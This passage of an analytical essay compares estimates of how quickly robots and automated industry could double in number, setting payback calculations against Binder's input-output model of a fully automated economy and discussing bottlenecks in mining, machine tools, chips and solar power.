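They consider this too short for two reasons. First, the $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory, because a manufacturer can spread the cost of a plant over perhaps ten years of production. If the stock has to double in one year, the robots must earn back the new plant's cost in that year, so the factory charge per robot is ten times as high, or five times as high if doubling takes two years. Second, factories take one to two years to build today, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all.

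These corrections lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay may make up half the cost of a robot. This estimate is rough, and their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years" for the real world.

They put more weight on a second method. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of plant and equipment. If all of that value were new plant and equipment, the capital would double in about two years. They expect better management by AI to shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

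*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes a similar payback calculation for a robot that earns $250,000 a year by replacing a worker paid $50,000. It adds that payback time need not limit growth at first, because investors would fund new robots long before the existing ones had earned enough to pay for them.

A robot that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for another in two weeks if the new one cost about $9,200, which is what Unitree spent on its average humanoid in 2025. At $35,000, Bank of America's estimate for the parts of a typical humanoid, it would take less than eight weeks.

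No robot on sale does nearly that much work. UBTECH's full-size humanoids cost roughly $77,000 each to make. If one works 1,000 hours a year at 40% of human speed, replacing labour that costs $20 an hour, it does $8,000 of work a year. It would need almost ten years to pay for another robot, and it would probably break down before then.

Even for a fully capable robot, a lower price shortens replication by much less than these paybacks suggest. Each new robot needs machines to build it, a place to work and a supply of power and materials, and these do not get cheaper when the robot does. They also take time to build. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series by the researcher Damon Binder, gives a formula for this delay. If capital produces new capital at a rate *a* per year, and new capital takes *L* years to start work, the growth rate *g* satisfies

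g = a × e^(−g × L)

When the delay is long compared with the doubling time, growth depends mostly on *L*, and a higher *a* helps only logarithmically.

The table assumes a one-year delay and $200,000 of plant for each robot, an invented figure. Without the delay, the stock would double in 69% of the payback time, because new robots start earning before the older ones have earned back their cost.

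| Cost of robot | Payback, robot alone | Payback, robot and plant | Doubling time, robot and plant, one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5 months | 15 months | 17 months |
| $35,000 | under 8 weeks | 12 months | 14–15 months |
| $9,200 | 2 weeks | 10–11 months | 13–14 months |

The cheapest robot costs 91% less than the most expensive one, but the doubling time falls by only about 20%.

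This also weakens one of Davidson and Hadshar's arguments for accelerating growth. They suggest that if robots follow the learning rate of the whole economy, costs will halve after three doublings and the growth rate will double. If T started at one year and halved after every third doubling, the stock would reach a billion in less than six years instead of 13.8. But T would be about three weeks by then, so the robots would have to build mines and power stations in weeks, which lower costs alone would not make possible.

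The most serious objection came from a reader of Forethought's note, who argued that cheap robot labour would raise the price of everything robots need, including land, raw materials and capital. A new mine takes more than a decade to go from exploration to a feasibility study, then another 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. The reader also expected interest rates to rise sharply, which would make mines harder to finance.

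The reply was that the estimates already include the cost of materials and capital, and that a three-year construction time does not limit doubling to once every three years. Robots could double every year if each three-year round of construction added enough mines for eight times as many robots. This answers the objection for deposits that companies have already explored, but it is less convincing for new ones. The number of robots would grow a thousandfold during ten years of exploration, and nobody would plan mines on that scale before the demand existed. According to the reply to another reader, a further weakness is that the estimates assume robot owners reinvest everything. If they reinvested only 20%, as the economy does today, doubling would take five times as long.

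### Copying a whole economy

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from physical production instead of wages. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder combines them with data on each industry's buildings and machines and how fast these wear out. He then calculates the fastest rate at which industry could grow if robots and AI did all the work and owners reinvested all the output.

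With only one all-purpose product, the growth rate would be

g = (1 − inputs − wear) / capital

where inputs, wear and capital are all measured per dollar of yearly output. Suppose that producing a dollar of output uses up 40 cents of inputs, wears out 10 cents of equipment and requires 80 cents of capital. Then g is 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625 a year, and output doubles in 1.1 years. Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries together, which also shows how large each would be in an economy growing at the maximum rate.

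The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these doubling times:

| How much plants run | Free labour | $30,000 robots | Robots and computing ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.81 years | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the year | 0.50 years | 0.55 years | 1.0 years |

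In the table, a tenfold increase in robot and chip costs lengthens the doubling time by 70–80%. With plants running around the clock, it would delay the billionth robot by more than eight years. Binder concludes that such an increase would not slow growth significantly, but this is true only in comparison with the payback method, where a robot ten times as expensive takes ten times as long to pay for itself.

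The effect is still modest for such a large change in cost, because robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy and data centres 0.5%. Construction makes up 19.5% and machinery 17.1%.

More expensive mining, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays raise the doubling time from 0.88 years to 1.2. If people also consume part of the output, it rises to about 2.2 years in Binder's main example. Changes in production methods would shorten it. Factories without people need no offices or canteens, and cheap robot labour would make it worthwhile to return to some older methods that used more workers and less machinery. With such changes, Binder's central estimate falls to between four and eight months.

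The main weakness of the method is that industry averages can hide a single scarce product. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that factories for the most advanced chips could be the bottleneck because they are complex and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of total capital, and that an economy could make up for long lead times by building more factories at once. But Binder had not studied chips in detail and accepted that a larger sector might hide a bottleneck.

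The same problem could affect the machines that grind roller screws, which have long delivery times. Binder's later calculations deliberately leave out waiting lists and count only the time needed to build each product. This makes sense for an economy whose industries have already grown to the right relative sizes, but it makes the estimate a poor guide to the first few years.

Economists also disagree about whether growth could continue at a constant rate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that this requires output to rise exactly in proportion to capital, and that even slightly diminishing returns would eventually slow growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several kinds of growth model and finds that machines able to copy themselves would raise growth dramatically.

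Binder's figures for mining suggest how both could be right. If worse deposits made mines and wells five times as capital-intensive, the doubling time would rise from 0.88 to 1.4 years. If they became 20 times as capital-intensive, it would rise to 4.2 years. Growth would slow gradually, after several doublings, but would still be much faster than today's.

### Machine tools, power and plants

If Binder is right, the number of humanoids in 2026 would have little effect on how fast an automated economy could grow. At $30,000 each, 70,000 robots are worth $2.1 billion, or about 0.006% of the $34 trillion of buildings, equipment and infrastructure in the US data. Machinery would matter far more, since its share of American output, now 1.1%, would have to rise about 16-fold. Binder notes that the machine tools needed to build more robots are in short supply.

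The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from today's economy while keeping consumption at its present level. Metals and machinery double within months because their output is small compared with what the planners of a growing economy would want. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. With plants running as they do now, utilities take 4.3 years to double and 1.9 more to double again. Running every plant around the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays lengthen it again to about four years.

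In this model, plants run around the clock, and the robot population starts near zero and passes 20 million in about the fourth year. To reach 20 million in the same time under the mixed-growth formula, with a one-year doubling time, ordinary factories would have to build about 870,000 robots a year from the start. At that rate, today's 70,000 robots would bring the date forward by only four weeks.

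Investment, like the starting stock, has a logarithmic effect on how long growth takes. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a robot-run sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13%, roughly what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, or 130 times less, it takes about twelve.

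Robots use little power themselves. Binder assumes about 1 kilowatt each, so ten million would need 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. Most of the new electricity would go to the industries that supply and build everything else.

Solar power could limit how fast those industries grow. A reader of Forethought's note cited research showing that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it. If all the energy from solar panels went into making more panels, their number would double in 0.7 to 2.8 years, with none left for robots or factories. Better panels could shorten the doubling time, and existing power stations could supply much of the energy for the first few doublings.

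Binder estimates that an economy powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected in 2030, would have a doubling time of 1.5 years, compared with 0.88 years for the present mix of energy sources. Another reader objected that a reliable supply would need far more than four hours of storage, and Binder agreed. The extra batteries would slow growth further.
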